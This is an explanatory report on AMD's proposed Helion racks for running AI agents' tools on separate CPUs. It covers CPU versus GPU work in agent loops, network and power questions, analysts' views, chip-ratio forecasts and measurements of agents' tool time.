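# Should AI agents run on separate CPU racks? Analysts on AMD's Helion design

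## What does an AI agent do on CPUs, and what does it do on GPUs?

In October 2026 the chipmaker AMD proposed that data centers run AI agents' tools on racks of CPUs, separate from the GPUs that run the agents' language models. Thomas (2026) reports in *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs* that analysts think the split could put expensive GPUs to better use, but that its demands on the network could complicate deployment and reduce the savings.

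An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. A simple chatbot answers a question in one step, while a coding agent may read several files, change two of them and run the project's tests over and over before it reports back.

This work runs on two kinds of chip. A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor in any ordinary computer, and it is good at running varied programs that branch, stop and start. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits the huge matrix multiplications in a language model. GPUs are the most common type of accelerator, a chip specialized for AI computation. In a data center, both kinds sit in servers, and the servers sit in racks, which are tall cabinets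 with shared power, cooling and network connections. Manufacturers increasingly design and sell a whole rack as a single machine.

A GPU server also contains CPUs. These host CPUs run the operating system, receive requests and send work to the GPUs, so even an agent's "GPU work" needs some CPU time.

### One coding request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find and fix a bug that makes a program reject 29 February as a date of birth. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's agent Codex handles such requests. *SAGA* (2026), a paper on scheduling agents' model calls, describes the same cycle of thought, action and observation and lists several popular agent frameworks that follow it.

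First, a program running on a CPU assembles the prompt, the text that the model will receive. In Codex, this includes standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the rules on which folders a command may write to, the current working folder and, at the end, the developer's own sentence. Software that builds prompts, calls the model, starts tools and decides what comes next is called orchestration. The GPU has not yet done any work on this request.

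The prompt then goes to the serving system that holds the model for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, normally on GPUs. Software first converts the text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (Pandey, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps on a typical serving system. The host software groups the request with others into a batch and launches the computations on the GPU. The GPU processes the whole prompt in one phase, called prefill, and then generates the answer token by token in another, called decode.

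During prefill, the GPU also fills the key-value (KV) cache, a store of intermediate results that let the model continue a text without reprocessing it from the start. The cache grows with every generated token and takes up GPU memory for as long as the serving system keeps it. When too little of that memory is free, new calls queue (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*). The GPU works throughout, while the host CPU spends a little time on each decoding step. The CPU that runs the orchestration mostly waits for the answer and can serve other agents in the meantime.

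A language model only produces tokens, so it cannot run a program itself. In this case, it outputs a short structured request, with a tool name and arguments, to run the shell command that starts the project's tests. The GPU's work for the round is then finished. The orchestration software reads the request and starts the command inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network connections the agent's code can reach. The CPU then compiles the program, launches the tests and collects their output. Tool execution is this work of carrying out the action the model chose. Together, tool execution and orchestration make up agent execution, which is everything an agent does apart from inference.

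While the tests run, the GPU may sit idle or process other users' requests. Either way, the serving system must decide whether to keep the KV cache, which ties up memory that other requests could use, or discard it and have the GPU process the old prompt again when the tests finish. *SAGA* identifies timing as the difficulty, because the system has to choose before it knows how long the tool call will last. A test suite might finish almost immediately or spend a long time compiling.

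If one test fails, the orchestration software appends the error message to the existing history and sends it all back for another round of inference. Bolin explains that Codex resends the full history each time but leaves the earlier part unchanged, because a serving system can reuse stored computation only for the part of the new prompt that exactly matches the start of the old one. If that computation is still cached, the GPU processes only the new lines before generating the next action, which might be an edit to the date-checking function. The CPU applies the edit and runs the tests again. The loop stops when the model outputs a message to the developer without another tool call.

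Much of what agents do is less tidy than this example. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) warns against treating tool execution as one kind of work, since a tool call can mean reading a file, running a shell command, fetching a web page or delegating a whole task to a subagent. A subagent calls its own model, which sends work back to a GPU. A web search spends much of its time waiting for somebody else's server, while neither chip has much to do for the request. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found a similar mixture within single applications: processor speed limits the sandboxes, memory limits searches of large databases, and the GPU limits the models. The share of an agent's time spent on tools therefore varies a good deal from task to task.

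CPUs and GPUs sometimes work on the same request at the same time. Wang and colleagues tested a research agent that launches many web searches in parallel and calls the model to summarize each result as it arrives, so tool calls and inference overlap. They also ran a coding agent twice on identical requests with the same random seed, and the number of model calls still differed widely between the runs. An operator therefore cannot tell from a request how much work it will create for either chip.

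*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) divides systems into those where the language model picks the next step and those where ordinary Python code does, and it calls the model the orchestrator in the first kind. This distinction makes little difference to the hardware question, because even when the model picks the step, a program on a CPU has to read that choice and act on it.

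### Allocated, busy and useful

Analysts hope for higher GPU utilization, meaning the share of a GPU's available capacity that does useful work. In practice, people use the word for several things. A GPU is allocated once an operator reserves it for a customer or model, even if it computes nothing, and its cost starts then. It is busy while it executes something. It does useful work only if what it executes brings a request closer to an answer without repeating computation already done.

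If the company has reserved a GPU for this one agent, that GPU is idle for the minutes that the developer's tests are running. If many agents share the GPU, it can stay busy with the other agents' prompts. A pause for a tool call leaves a GPU idle only when no other request is ready, or when the serving system doesn't have enough memory to admit one.

A GPU can be busy without doing useful work, and this is hard to see from outside. Wang and colleagues studied serving systems under a rising load of agents. Once memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results, ran short, the software discarded the caches of agents that were waiting for their tools. When those agents returned, the GPU had to compute the same results again. This made its tensor cores, the units that do the matrix arithmetic, busier, but much of the extra activity was waste. An operator who looked only at tensor core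 activity would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

Utilization can also refer to memory. The popular serving program vLLM has a setting named "gpu_memory_utilization", which Pandey and colleagues use as the fraction of a GPU's memory that the program may use. A GPU can be idle even when this setting is high. So a claim that a design "raises utilization" is hard to assess until its author says which of these quantities went up.

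### Co-location and separation

For an agent, CPUs keep the GPUs supplied with work during inference and run the orchestration and tools. AMD argues in its advice to data-center planners that these two jobs call for different kinds of CPU. AMD has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells CPUs for both, but the underlying distinction is sound. Supplying a GPU with work means handling a steady stream of short tasks on time, whereas a test suite can occupy many processor cores at once and then release them.

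The dispute over AMD's proposal is about where agent execution should happen. It can be co-located with inference, on the host CPUs of the GPU servers or at least in the same rack, or separated onto CPU machines apart from the GPU servers.

| | Co-location | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and tools run on | host CPUs, or CPU servers in the same rack as the GPUs | CPU machines elsewhere |
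| Host CPUs in the GPU servers | feed the GPUs and may also run tools | feed the GPUs only |
| Prompts and answers travel | inside one server or rack | across a wider network |
| To get more CPU capacity for tools, an operator | changes the make-up of the server or rack | adds CPU machines and leaves the GPU servers alone |

Separation does not remove the CPUs from GPU servers, then. It relieves them of the tools.

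An agent's CPU and GPU work can run on the same machine or on separate ones, and both arrangements are already in everyday use. A developer who runs Codex on a laptop has a rough form of separation, with the agent's loop and tests on the laptop and the model in OpenAI's data centers. Researchers use either arrangement, depending on what they want to study. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) used a single machine, running the tools on its CPU and the model on its GPU. *AgentLens* (2026) sent all model calls to a remote service so that its server carried only the orchestration, the tools and the agents' accumulated context. *Beyond Energy* (2026) put its agents on separate cloud machines that reached the model through a proxy server, to include realistic communication overhead. Gibson (2026) reports in *AMD Helion brings agentic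 AI compute at rack scale* that Helion allows both layouts, with one rack that holds only CPUs and another that mixes CPUs and GPUs.

The arrangement of machines affects what an experimenter will measure. Chang and colleagues note that the same application can look limited by its model if the model is slow, by its tools if the sandbox is slow, or by the network if its parts are far apart. A figure for "time lost to tools" therefore applies to an agent on one particular arrangement, and using it for another requires justification.

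### Disaggregated inference is a different split

"Disaggregated inference" divides the model's own work between two pools of GPUs, so it is different from AMD's proposal, although the name sounds like a description of it. One pool handles prefill, in which the model reads the prompt, and the other handles decode, in which it generates text. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, while decode depends more on how quickly the GPU can fetch data from its memory. Separating them lets operators tune each pool for its task, or even buy different chips for it.

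Pandey and colleagues express the resulting planning problem in a formula. Let *m* be the number of GPUs for prefill and *n* the number for decode, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the requests per second that one GPU can sustain in each pool. Every request has to pass through both pools, so the whole system completes

min(*m* × *c*₁, *n* × *c*₂)

requests per second. Extra GPUs in the pool that already has capacity to spare add nothing. The same reasoning applies to a pool of CPUs and a pool of GPUs that serve agents together, provided that each request needs both, which is one reason why the two ideas are easy to confuse.

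Separation divides the model from the tools, and mostly text passes between them, with prompts going to the model and tool requests coming back. Disaggregated inference divides a single model call, so the prefill GPUs must pass the KV cache to the decode GPUs. For each token, that cache holds sets of numbers from every layer of the model, so it is far larger than the token's text, which takes only a few bytes. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulates systems that also divide each phase between attention, which relates tokens to one another, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. These systems can use a different accelerator for each part.

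In the technical literature, "colocated" can also describe how inference is run. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) uses the word for a system in which the same GPU does both prefill and decode. Whether to split inference this way is independent of where the agent's tools run. A data center could run tests on a CPU rack, read prompts on one group of GPUs and generate text on another, or it could keep the tools on the host CPUs and still split inference.

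## What did AMD announce?

AMD announced Helion, a blueprint for a rack, on 12 October 2026 at the Open Compute Project's Global Summit. AMD supplies the design and the processors, and server manufacturers build and sell the racks. Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) plan to support it, according to *AMD, AI 에이전트용 서버 랙 공개…CPU·GPU 필요에 따라 조합* (박, 2026). A plan to support Helion commits these companies to much less than announcing a product with a price and a delivery date would.

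The Open Compute Project (OCP) is an industry organization that Facebook started in 2011 so that companies could share designs for data-center hardware. Any manufacturer can build to the specifications published there. A year before Helion, Facebook's parent company, Meta, introduced a double-width rack for AI at the same summit, and AMD (2025) presented a GPU system built on it, called Helios. Helios is a large machine for training and running models, while Helion is a newer, smaller design for agents.

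AMD calls Helion an open design. Gibson reports that AMD based it on an OCP specification and, as of October, planned to contribute Helion's own specification to the project but had not yet done so. The openness applies to the rack and its software rather than to the chips, since both of AMD's example configurations use AMD processors throughout.

### A rack of CPUs and an all-in-one rack

AMD gave two examples of what manufacturers could build, and Gibson reports that customers can have almost any other mix.

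One example rack holds only CPUs. AMD intends it for hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large data centers. It has up to 32,768 CPU cores, each of which can run a program independently, and it connects to inference systems elsewhere. In the earlier date-of-birth bug example, the agent's sandbox and the project's tests would run in this rack, and the agent would send every prompt outside the rack to the model.

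The number of chips follows from the number of cores. Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers* identifies the processor as the EPYC 9996, a 256-core chip from AMD's sixth generation of server CPUs, code-named Venice. The rack therefore holds

32,768 ÷ 256 = 128 CPUs.

A full CPU-only Helion rack has about seven times as many CPUs as a Helios rack, which is AMD's GPU system. *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores* (Killian, 2026) describes a Helios rack as having eighteen trays, each with four GPUs and one CPU. The gap in cores is probably wider, because AMD makes different versions of the chip for the two jobs. The trade publication Converge Digest lists a 96-core, high-frequency version for servers that host GPUs and a 256-core version for running many agent sandboxes at once. If Helios uses the 96-core chip, it has 1,728 cores, and a full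 Helion rack has about 19 times as many.

These two versions match AMD's distinction between feeding GPUs and running tools. A customer who moves the tools off the host CPUs has to buy another rack of processors to run them.

AMD's other example is an all-in-one rack for ordinary companies, which combines three kinds of server: CPU servers for agents, GPU servers for inference and general-purpose servers for supporting work. ServerNews' *AMD «загнала» ИИ-агентов в стойку Helion* (2026) reports that the rack holds up to 16 MI350P GPUs. In its advice to data-center planners, AMD describes the MI350P as an air-cooled GPU that suits the power and cooling limits of standard enterprise servers. A company could run both its agents and their model on this rack, without a separate GPU system.

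Only the CPU-only rack puts agent execution and inference on separate racks. In the all-in-one version, the tools and the model share a rack, which is a form of co-location. The analysts' remarks in Network World about GPU utilization and network demands therefore apply to the CPU-only design. A claim about "Helion" that doesn't specify the version could refer to either one.

| | Helion, CPU-only | Helion, all-in-one | Helios |
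|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | hyperscalers' agents | enterprise agents and inference | training and inference of large models |
| CPUs | up to 128 | varies with the configuration | 18 |
| GPUs | none | up to 16 MI350P | 72 MI455X |
| Where the agents' model runs | in another system | in the same rack | in the same rack, if host CPUs run the tools |

*AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack* (Udinmwen, 2026) combines the two examples into one rack with up to 32,768 cores and 16 GPUs, but the core count belongs to the rack without GPUs. It also reports 74 petaflops for the design, or 74 million billion arithmetic operations per second. If the 16 GPUs account for all of that, each contributes about 4.6 petaflops. Such figures are theoretical peaks and depend heavily on how precisely the chip stores each number.

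### How a CPU rack reaches the model

The CPU-only rack cannot answer a prompt by itself, so its agents must send their model calls to a GPU system. A large operator will have many GPU systems, running different models under different loads, and will need a way to choose one for each call.

Software called a router, or sometimes a token router, does this job. It receives a model call from an agent, checks which model the agent needs, and forwards the call to a system that has that model loaded and has spare capacity. The answer then goes back to the agent. The router runs on ordinary CPUs, so an operator could place it in the CPU rack or next to the GPUs.

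Sending each prompt to the least busy system would be simple but often wasteful, because the GPUs that handled an agent's previous prompt may still hold its KV cache. A good router therefore weighs queue length against the chance of finding a usable cache, because poor routing can keep GPUs busy with repeated work.

The term "router" can mislead because some language models contain a component of the same name, which sends each token to one of several specialized parts of the network during inference. A router between racks directs whole model calls and has no part in the model's calculations.

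In Gibson's report, AMD describes the CPU-only rack's connections to inference systems but not the rules for choosing among them. The description also doesn't require those systems to come from AMD. Killian writes that customers can deploy Helion with or without Helios. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, argued in the summit's opening keynote that data centers will need a mix of CPUs, GPUs and single-purpose chips.

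Inference may itself run on more than one kind of machine. Converge Digest reports that AMD and the chipmaker Cerebras have designed a system in which Helios processes the prompt and Cerebras hardware generates the answer. If an agent on a separate Helion rack used this disaggregated inference system, each of its steps would rely on three kinds of hardware.

### What does 102 Tb/s of networking mean?

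Helion's specifications include up to 102.4 terabits per second (Tb/s) of network bandwidth, with no explanation of what the figure measures. It could be the combined bandwidth of the servers' connections, the capacity of the switch that joins them or the amount of traffic that can leave the rack, and these can differ greatly.

One reading fits the CPU-only rack exactly. If each of the 128 CPUs had its own connection of 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), the total would be

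128 × 800 Gb/s = 102,400 Gb/s = 102.4 Tb/s.

This comes to about 3.1 Gb/s for each of the 32,768 cores. AMD advertises a suitable 800 Gb/s network card in its Helios brochure. However, one link per CPU is an inference from the arithmetic, and AMD has not confirmed it.

This is doubtful because ServerNews gives the 102.4 Tb/s figure for the all-in-one rack, which has GPUs and presumably far fewer CPUs. Sixteen GPUs with one 800 Gb/s link each would account for only 12.8 Tb/s. The remaining 89.6 Tb/s would need 112 more of these links, which seems like a lot for the rack's other servers.

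The number is also the total capacity of a single top-end Ethernet switch chip, such as Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, which can serve 128 ports at 800 Gb/s. If AMD quoted the capacity of the rack's switch, the same figure could apply to both configurations, whatever servers they contained. This explanation fits the reports better, but it is also an inference. It would make the figure less informative, because the attached servers may not come close to using the switch's full capacity.

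Under either reading, the total does not show how much traffic can pass between the CPU rack and the GPUs, because some of a switch's ports connect servers within the rack and only the rest lead out. Whether the outgoing links are fast enough for agents is covered later, in the discussion of network demands.

### Power, price and performance

AMD did not disclose a price or any measured performance for Helion. The company offered liquid-cooled and air-cooled versions, but Udinmwen noted that AMD's slides had no details of power and cooling.

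A month later, EconoTimes' *AMD's Helion Range Has More Than 10 Certified Rack Models* (2026), dated 12 November, gave power figures of about 120 kilowatts for a liquid-cooled CPU rack and 60 kilowatts for an air-cooled one. The article cites no source for either figure, so both need confirmation before anyone uses them to plan a building.

If they are right, the largest configuration probably requires liquid cooling. Divided among 128 CPUs, 120 kilowatts is about 940 watts for each chip, its memory and its share of the rack's other equipment. An air-cooled rack with the same 128 chips would have about 470 watts for each. The largest EPYC chip of the previous generation is rated at 500 watts without memory or networking. An air-cooled Helion would therefore need fewer or lower-power chips, and would probably have far fewer than 32,768 cores.

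Gibson reports AMD's claim that customers can deploy Helion in their existing infrastructure. Many conventional data centers supply about 10 kilowatts to a rack, and even the air-cooled CPU rack would need several times that. The claim is more plausible for a small all-in-one rack, which a manufacturer can fill to suit the available power, than for a full rack of CPUs.

The missing performance results matter even more for judging the design. The core count sets an upper limit on how many sandboxes can run at full speed at once. If an operator reserved two cores for each sandbox, a full rack could hold 16,384 of them, or 4,096 with eight cores each. Neither number measures how quickly an agent would finish its task, which also depends on the model it calls over the network. To compare Helion with running tools on host CPUs, a buyer would need performance results and costs for the same agents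 completing the same tasks on both.

### Which rack, and when?

Reports agree on the rack's general size but not on which version of the Open Rack standard it follows. Killian and ServerNews give version 3, while Tom's Hardware gives version 4. Open Rack is OCP's alternative to the traditional 19-inch server rack and holds equipment 21 inches wide. Killian puts the outside width at about 24 inches, half that of the double-width rack Helios needs. ServerNews adds that Helion is 44 units tall, so 128 CPUs would mean almost three per unit of height, before allowing space for switches and power equipment.

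The evidence for version 3 is somewhat stronger, since ServerNews links to AMD's own release and gives the height in that version's terms. The version matters because the standard also covers how the rack delivers electricity to its servers. A buyer with existing Open Rack equipment would have to confirm the version before ordering.

The reports also disagree about dates. Gibson, ServerNews and 박 write that AMD planned to make configurations available in November 2026, but the headline in Tom's Hardware gives 2027 as the shipping year. The first three all follow AMD's announcement, so they amount to one source. Both dates could be right if manufacturers took orders in November and delivered the racks in 2027, but AMD has not described such a schedule.

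As a rough comparison, Helios took about a year to go from its showing at the OCP summit to running at customers. AMD showed it in October 2025, and on 4 November 2026 Su told investors that the first racks were running at customers including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI (杨, 2026, *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*). Helion should be simpler to bring to market because it uses a narrower, more established type of rack, and its CPU-only version contains no GPUs. Even so, one month from announcement to availability was an ambitious target.

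As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether any manufacturer had shipped a Helion rack or listed one for sale. EconoTimes reported more than ten certified models but did not say who had certified them or would make them, and it mentioned no deliveries. Lenovo, HPE, Dell and Supermicro all plan to support Helion. Su told investors that the four companies would begin delivering rack systems in the fourth quarter, but she was describing Helios systems.

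## What did the analysts say?

The day after AMD's announcement, Network World published Thomas's article on Helion, with comments from analysts at Omdia, Gartner and Forrester. These firms study the technology market and advise companies on what to buy.

Agents could raise demand for CPUs. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at Omdia, said the industry expects a large change in the ratio of GPUs to CPUs, "going from 16:1 to 4:1 and eventually 1:1". The GPU figure also includes custom AI chips. Lian Jye Su gave no measurement to support the expectation and no date for any of the steps.

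Kanishka Chauhan, a senior principal analyst at Gartner, saw less novelty in the design. Chauhan said AMD's approach follows a division of work that companies already use, since CPUs already do much of the orchestration around a model, and does not fundamentally change how AI applications are designed. That fits the coding agent described earlier, whose loop and tests run on a CPU whether or not the data center has a Helion rack. If Chauhan is right, a company could move its agents to separate racks without redesigning them, but any benefit would have to come from the new location, because CPUs were already doing this work.

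Charlie Dai, a principal analyst at Forrester, took up separation itself and what it would allow data centers to do.

The trade-off between busier GPUs and network demands that may erode the savings comes from one sentence at the top of the article, which Thomas credits to unnamed "analysts." The sentence does not show which of them raised the network warning, so it is best attributed to the group. The warning is also worded cautiously, since the savings could shrink and still be worth having. The sentence includes no figure for the savings or the erosion.

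### A trade-off that AMD also describes

Neither Lian Jye Su nor Chauhan argued for or against AMD's design. Their remarks are compatible, since one person could expect many more CPUs, regard the division of work as old, hope for busier GPUs and worry about the network.

AMD accepts much of the warning too. In AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026), published five months before Helion, the executive Dan McNamara argues for racks of CPUs alongside the GPU racks. He also warns that GPUs wait if the CPU racks are too small, and that agents stall "if networking is an afterthought". AMD and the analysts therefore agree on what an operator stands to gain and lose, but neither says how much, so it remains unclear whether the design is a good purchase.

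McNamara goes further than Lian Jye Su, arguing that many planners hear that agents need more CPUs and wrongly conclude that they should put more CPUs in their GPU servers. A CPU-to-GPU ratio does not determine where the chips should go. An operator could reach 1:1 by building GPU servers with four times as many CPUs, by adding CPU servers to the same rack, or by buying separate racks. Lian Jye Su's forecast is compatible with all of these, so it supports AMD's claim that agents need more CPUs but not its claim about separate racks.

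### From 16:1 to 1:1

Chipmakers make similar forecasts but start from different ratios of GPUs to CPUs. *All Eyes on CPU* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, quotes Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as telling investors in April that the ratio had already moved from eight GPUs per CPU to four and was heading towards parity. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, gave the same figures and thought CPUs might eventually outnumber GPUs. McNamara puts the starting point at four to eight GPUs per CPU.

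All of the estimates end at about 1:1, or one GPU for each CPU. The size of the change is much less certain because the starting ratios differ. A move from 16:1 means sixteen times as many CPUs for each GPU, while a move from 4:1 means four times as many. Some of the disagreement may come from what each speaker counts. Lian Jye Su includes custom accelerators, for instance, and an average over every machine in use would differ from the ratio in new ones.

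AMD's own hardware shows how far along the change is. With 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs, a Helios rack is already at 4:1, the middle step in Lian Jye Su's forecast, before its owner buys a single Helion rack. To reach 1:1, the owner would need 72 CPUs in total, which is 72 − 18 = 54 more. A full CPU-only Helion rack holds 128, so it could bring

128 ÷ 54 ≈ 2.4

An operator with 64 Helios racks would need 27 full Helion racks to reach a 1:1 ratio of CPUs to GPUs, or roughly two new CPU racks for every five GPU racks. That is a substantial purchase for a large data center.

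Helios's ratio of four GPUs to each CPU isn't new either. In the notes to its July announcement, AMD (2026) describes testing the MI350P in an ordinary server with eight GPUs and two CPUs.

### Why counting chips misleads

The test server has two 48-core CPUs, or 12 cores per GPU. If Helios uses AMD's 96-core chips, it has 24 cores per GPU, twice as many, with the same ratio of four GPUs to each CPU.

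The range in AMD's current product line is far wider. *AMD Announces EPYC 9006 CPUs, Instinct MI400X GPUs, And More* (Killian, 2026) reports that chips in this one family have from 8 to 256 cores. An operator who added 54 of the smallest chips to a Helios rack would gain 432 cores, and one who added 54 of the largest would gain 13,824, yet both could truthfully report a 1:1 ratio of CPUs to GPUs.

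| System | GPUs | CPUs | GPU-to-CPU ratio | CPU cores per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's MI350P test server | 8 | 2 with 48 cores | 4:1 | 12 |
| Helios, assuming 96-core CPUs | 72 | 18 | 4:1 | 24 |
| The same Helios plus 54 CPUs with 96 cores | 72 | 72 | 1:1 | 96 |
| The same Helios plus 54 CPUs with 256 cores | 72 | 72 | 1:1 | 216 |

Because Helion's chips have 256 cores each, quadrupling the number of CPUs increases the number of cores ninefold, from 24 per GPU to 216. Getting the same 13,824 extra cores from Intel's 128-core Xeon would take 108 chips instead of 54. That would raise the ratio from one CPU per GPU to 1.75, even though the total number of cores would be the same.

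A small calculation shows what the ratio depends on. Suppose that *N* agents are active and that at any moment a share *f* of them are running tools, each on *k* cores of a CPU with *C* cores. The others are waiting for the model, and one GPU can serve *b* of them at once. The operator needs *N* × *f* × *k* ÷ *C* CPUs for the tools and *N* × (1 − *f*) ÷ *b* GPUs for the model. Dividing the second number by the first gives

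GPUs per CPU = (1 − *f*) × *C* ÷ (*f* × *k* × *b*).

In a simple invented example, half the agents are running tools, which use two cores each, and the other half are using GPUs, which each serve 32 agents at a time. The tools then need 64 CPU cores for every GPU. (This leaves out the CPUs that feed the GPUs.) The operator needs four GPUs per CPU if the CPUs have 256 cores, but one GPU per CPU for the same work if they have 64. A fall in the GPU-to-CPU ratio from 4:1 to 1:1 could therefore mean that agents had begun to use their tools far more, or only that the operator had bought CPUs with fewer cores.

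The ratio also changes when GPUs improve. If a new GPU could serve 64 of these agents at once instead of 32, the operator would need half as many GPUs but the same number of CPUs, so the ratio would fall from 4:1 to 2:1.

Cores are a better unit of comparison than chips, but they also differ in speed, memory and how many threads (separate streams of instructions) each can handle. AMD bases its claim to fit the most agents in a rack on a count of threads under a theoretical workload, and it warns in its notes that real capacity will vary with the model, memory and software. Power also affects the comparison. AMD's largest CPU has 2.9 times as many cores as Nvidia's 88-core Vera, but AMD estimates an advantage of only 2.08 times for whole racks limited to 100 kilowatts each. An operator planning a purchase would learn more from measuring how many of its own agents finish their tasks per hour,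 per kilowatt and per dollar than from any ratio of chips.

### What kind of evidence is this?

The analysts' remarks are short expert judgments, useful for learning what the industry expects and which problems buyers should ask about. They can't show how much idle GPU time separation would recover, because neither Lian Jye Su's ratio nor the article's summary comes with measurements. Network World had covered research closer to that question two months earlier. Swain (2026) reported in *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* that researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas had found bottlenecks between CPUs and GPUs when agents work in several steps.

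Lian Jye Su agrees with the chipmakers, but this also adds less support for their forecasts than it might seem to. An analyst who reports what "the industry" expects may be repeating the views of Intel and AMD, which are part of that industry, so the same opinion may be counted several times.

Companies' spending is harder to dismiss. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Nvidia, known for its GPUs, began selling its Vera CPU separately, and that Arm, which had long licensed designs to other firms, introduced its own CPU. Tom's Hardware reports that server CPU prices rose by as much as 20% from March as demand shifted. Both developments suggest demand for the chips, but scarce supply can also raise prices, and Intel had already admitted that it could not make enough. A CPU shortage also doesn't show whether buyers will install the chips in separate racks.

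Santosh Janardhan, head of infrastructure at Meta, said at AMD's July event that CPUs had become at least as important as GPUs and that the code agents write "still needs to run somewhere". Janardhan presumably knows what Meta's data centers need, but Meta is a major AMD customer and the remarks were part of AMD's keynote.

### AMD's stake in the answer

AMD expects the server CPU market to exceed $200 billion a year by 2030, and it has raised this forecast quickly. It once expected growth of 18% a year. In May 2026, McNamara wrote that the market would grow by more than 35% a year and pass $120 billion by 2030. *苏姿丰将2026年称为“推理之年”* (张, 2026) reports that by October, Lisa Su was forecasting growth of about 50% a year, and that she told the Open Compute Project summit AMD had raised its estimate three times in nine months.

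These figures are consistent if the growth starts from 2025. The May forecast implies a market of 120 ÷ 1.35⁵ ≈ $27 billion in that year, and the October one implies 200 ÷ 1.5⁵ ≈ $26 billion. Lisa Su put the market a year earlier at about $20 billion. At the old rate of 18%, a $26 billion market would reach only about $60 billion in 2030. AMD has therefore more than tripled its estimate for the same year, mainly because of agents. Demand may have changed that much, but a forecast that changes this much within months is a poor basis for deciding how many racks to install for several years.

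Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) urges caution about AMD's projections. In about a year, AMD raised its forecast for AI accelerators from $500 billion by 2028 to $1.4 trillion by 2030. The AI industry also depends partly on circular financing, in which suppliers and customers invest in one another. For example, AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which is buying its GPUs.

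AMD would gain a great deal from the future it describes. Saleem's *AMD Says It Now Controls Nearly Half Of The Data Center CPU Market* (2026) gives AMD's own estimate of its share as 46%. If AMD kept that share of a $200 billion market, it would sell $92 billion of server CPUs a year. For comparison, its whole data-center business, including GPUs, brought in $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects Data Center Above 80% of Revenue in 2027* (2026). On the earnings call that followed, AMD stressed demand for CPUs that run agents, according to Hsiao's *AMD expands server CPU ambitions* (2026).

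AMD would gain from any rise in the number of CPUs per GPU, and it would gain more if those CPUs went into separate racks. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* (2026) asks whether operators will come to buy CPUs and GPUs as a tightly matched pair instead of choosing each separately. Nvidia, which dominates the GPU market, now has a CPU to pair with its GPUs. If operators buy matched pairs, AMD loses a CPU sale whenever Nvidia wins a GPU sale, but if the agents run in their own rack, AMD can still compete for that rack, whoever supplied the GPUs.

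AMD could still be right, but it would have reason to recommend separate racks even if they saved its customers little. The analysts' warning about the network therefore deserves more weight, and so does McNamara's, because it runs against AMD's interest.

AMD's forecasts may also explain why the analysts put GPU utilization first. Converge Digest lists $1.4 trillion for accelerators and the $200 billion for server CPUs, a ratio of seven to one. Many of those CPUs will go into non-AI servers, so the gap within AI systems is probably wider. Even with one CPU for every GPU, most of the money would be in the GPUs, so an operator might reasonably buy extra CPUs, and leave some idle, to keep the GPUs busy.

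### Claims that measurements can test

The remarks in Network World contain four claims that somebody could check. The table gives a result that would count against each of them.

| Claim | Made by | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents create enough CPU work to affect how operators build data centers | Lian Jye Su | Agents spend nearly all their time on inference or waiting for outside services |
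| Separation raises GPU utilization | "analysts" | GPUs do just as much useful work when the tools run on the host CPUs |
| Separation makes heavy demands on the network | "analysts" | Traffic between the racks is light, and the added delay is tiny beside the time a model call takes |
| Those demands reduce the savings | "analysts" | The extra network equipment and labor cost little compared with the GPU capacity recovered |

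One of these claims can be false even if the others are true. Agents might spend most of their time on tools, but if other users' requests keep the GPUs full, separating the racks would recover almost no GPU time. The network might also carry the agents' text easily but cost too much to install and run. The claim about CPU work comes first, though, because an operator has little reason to move the tools if they barely use the CPUs they run on.

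## How much of an agent's time goes to CPU work?

In published measurements, tools take from a tenth to nine tenths of the time an agent needs to finish a task, depending mainly on what the tools do. An agent that searches a huge document collection on its own server spends most of its time on tools, while one that writes code often spends more of its time waiting for the model.

These shares are a poor guide to how many CPUs an operator needs. A tool that compiles a program and a tool that waits for a website can take equally long, but only the first keeps a processor busy.

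### Five agents on three machines

Several later studies build on measurements from Georgia Tech and Intel. *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Wang and Krishna, 2025) timed five agents on a server with a 48-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia B200 GPU. The April 2026 revision, which has a new title and two more authors, used two other machines. One has a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX 6000 Pro GPU, and the other has Nvidia's 72-core Grace CPU and H200 GPU.

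Document retrieval had the highest share in the first version. The agent answered questions by searching 305 gigabytes of web text for relevant passages. The search took 6 to 8 seconds and ran on the CPU because the collection was too big for the GPU's memory. The model then wrote the answer in less than half a second. Retrieval accounted for 84.5 to 90.6% of the total time.

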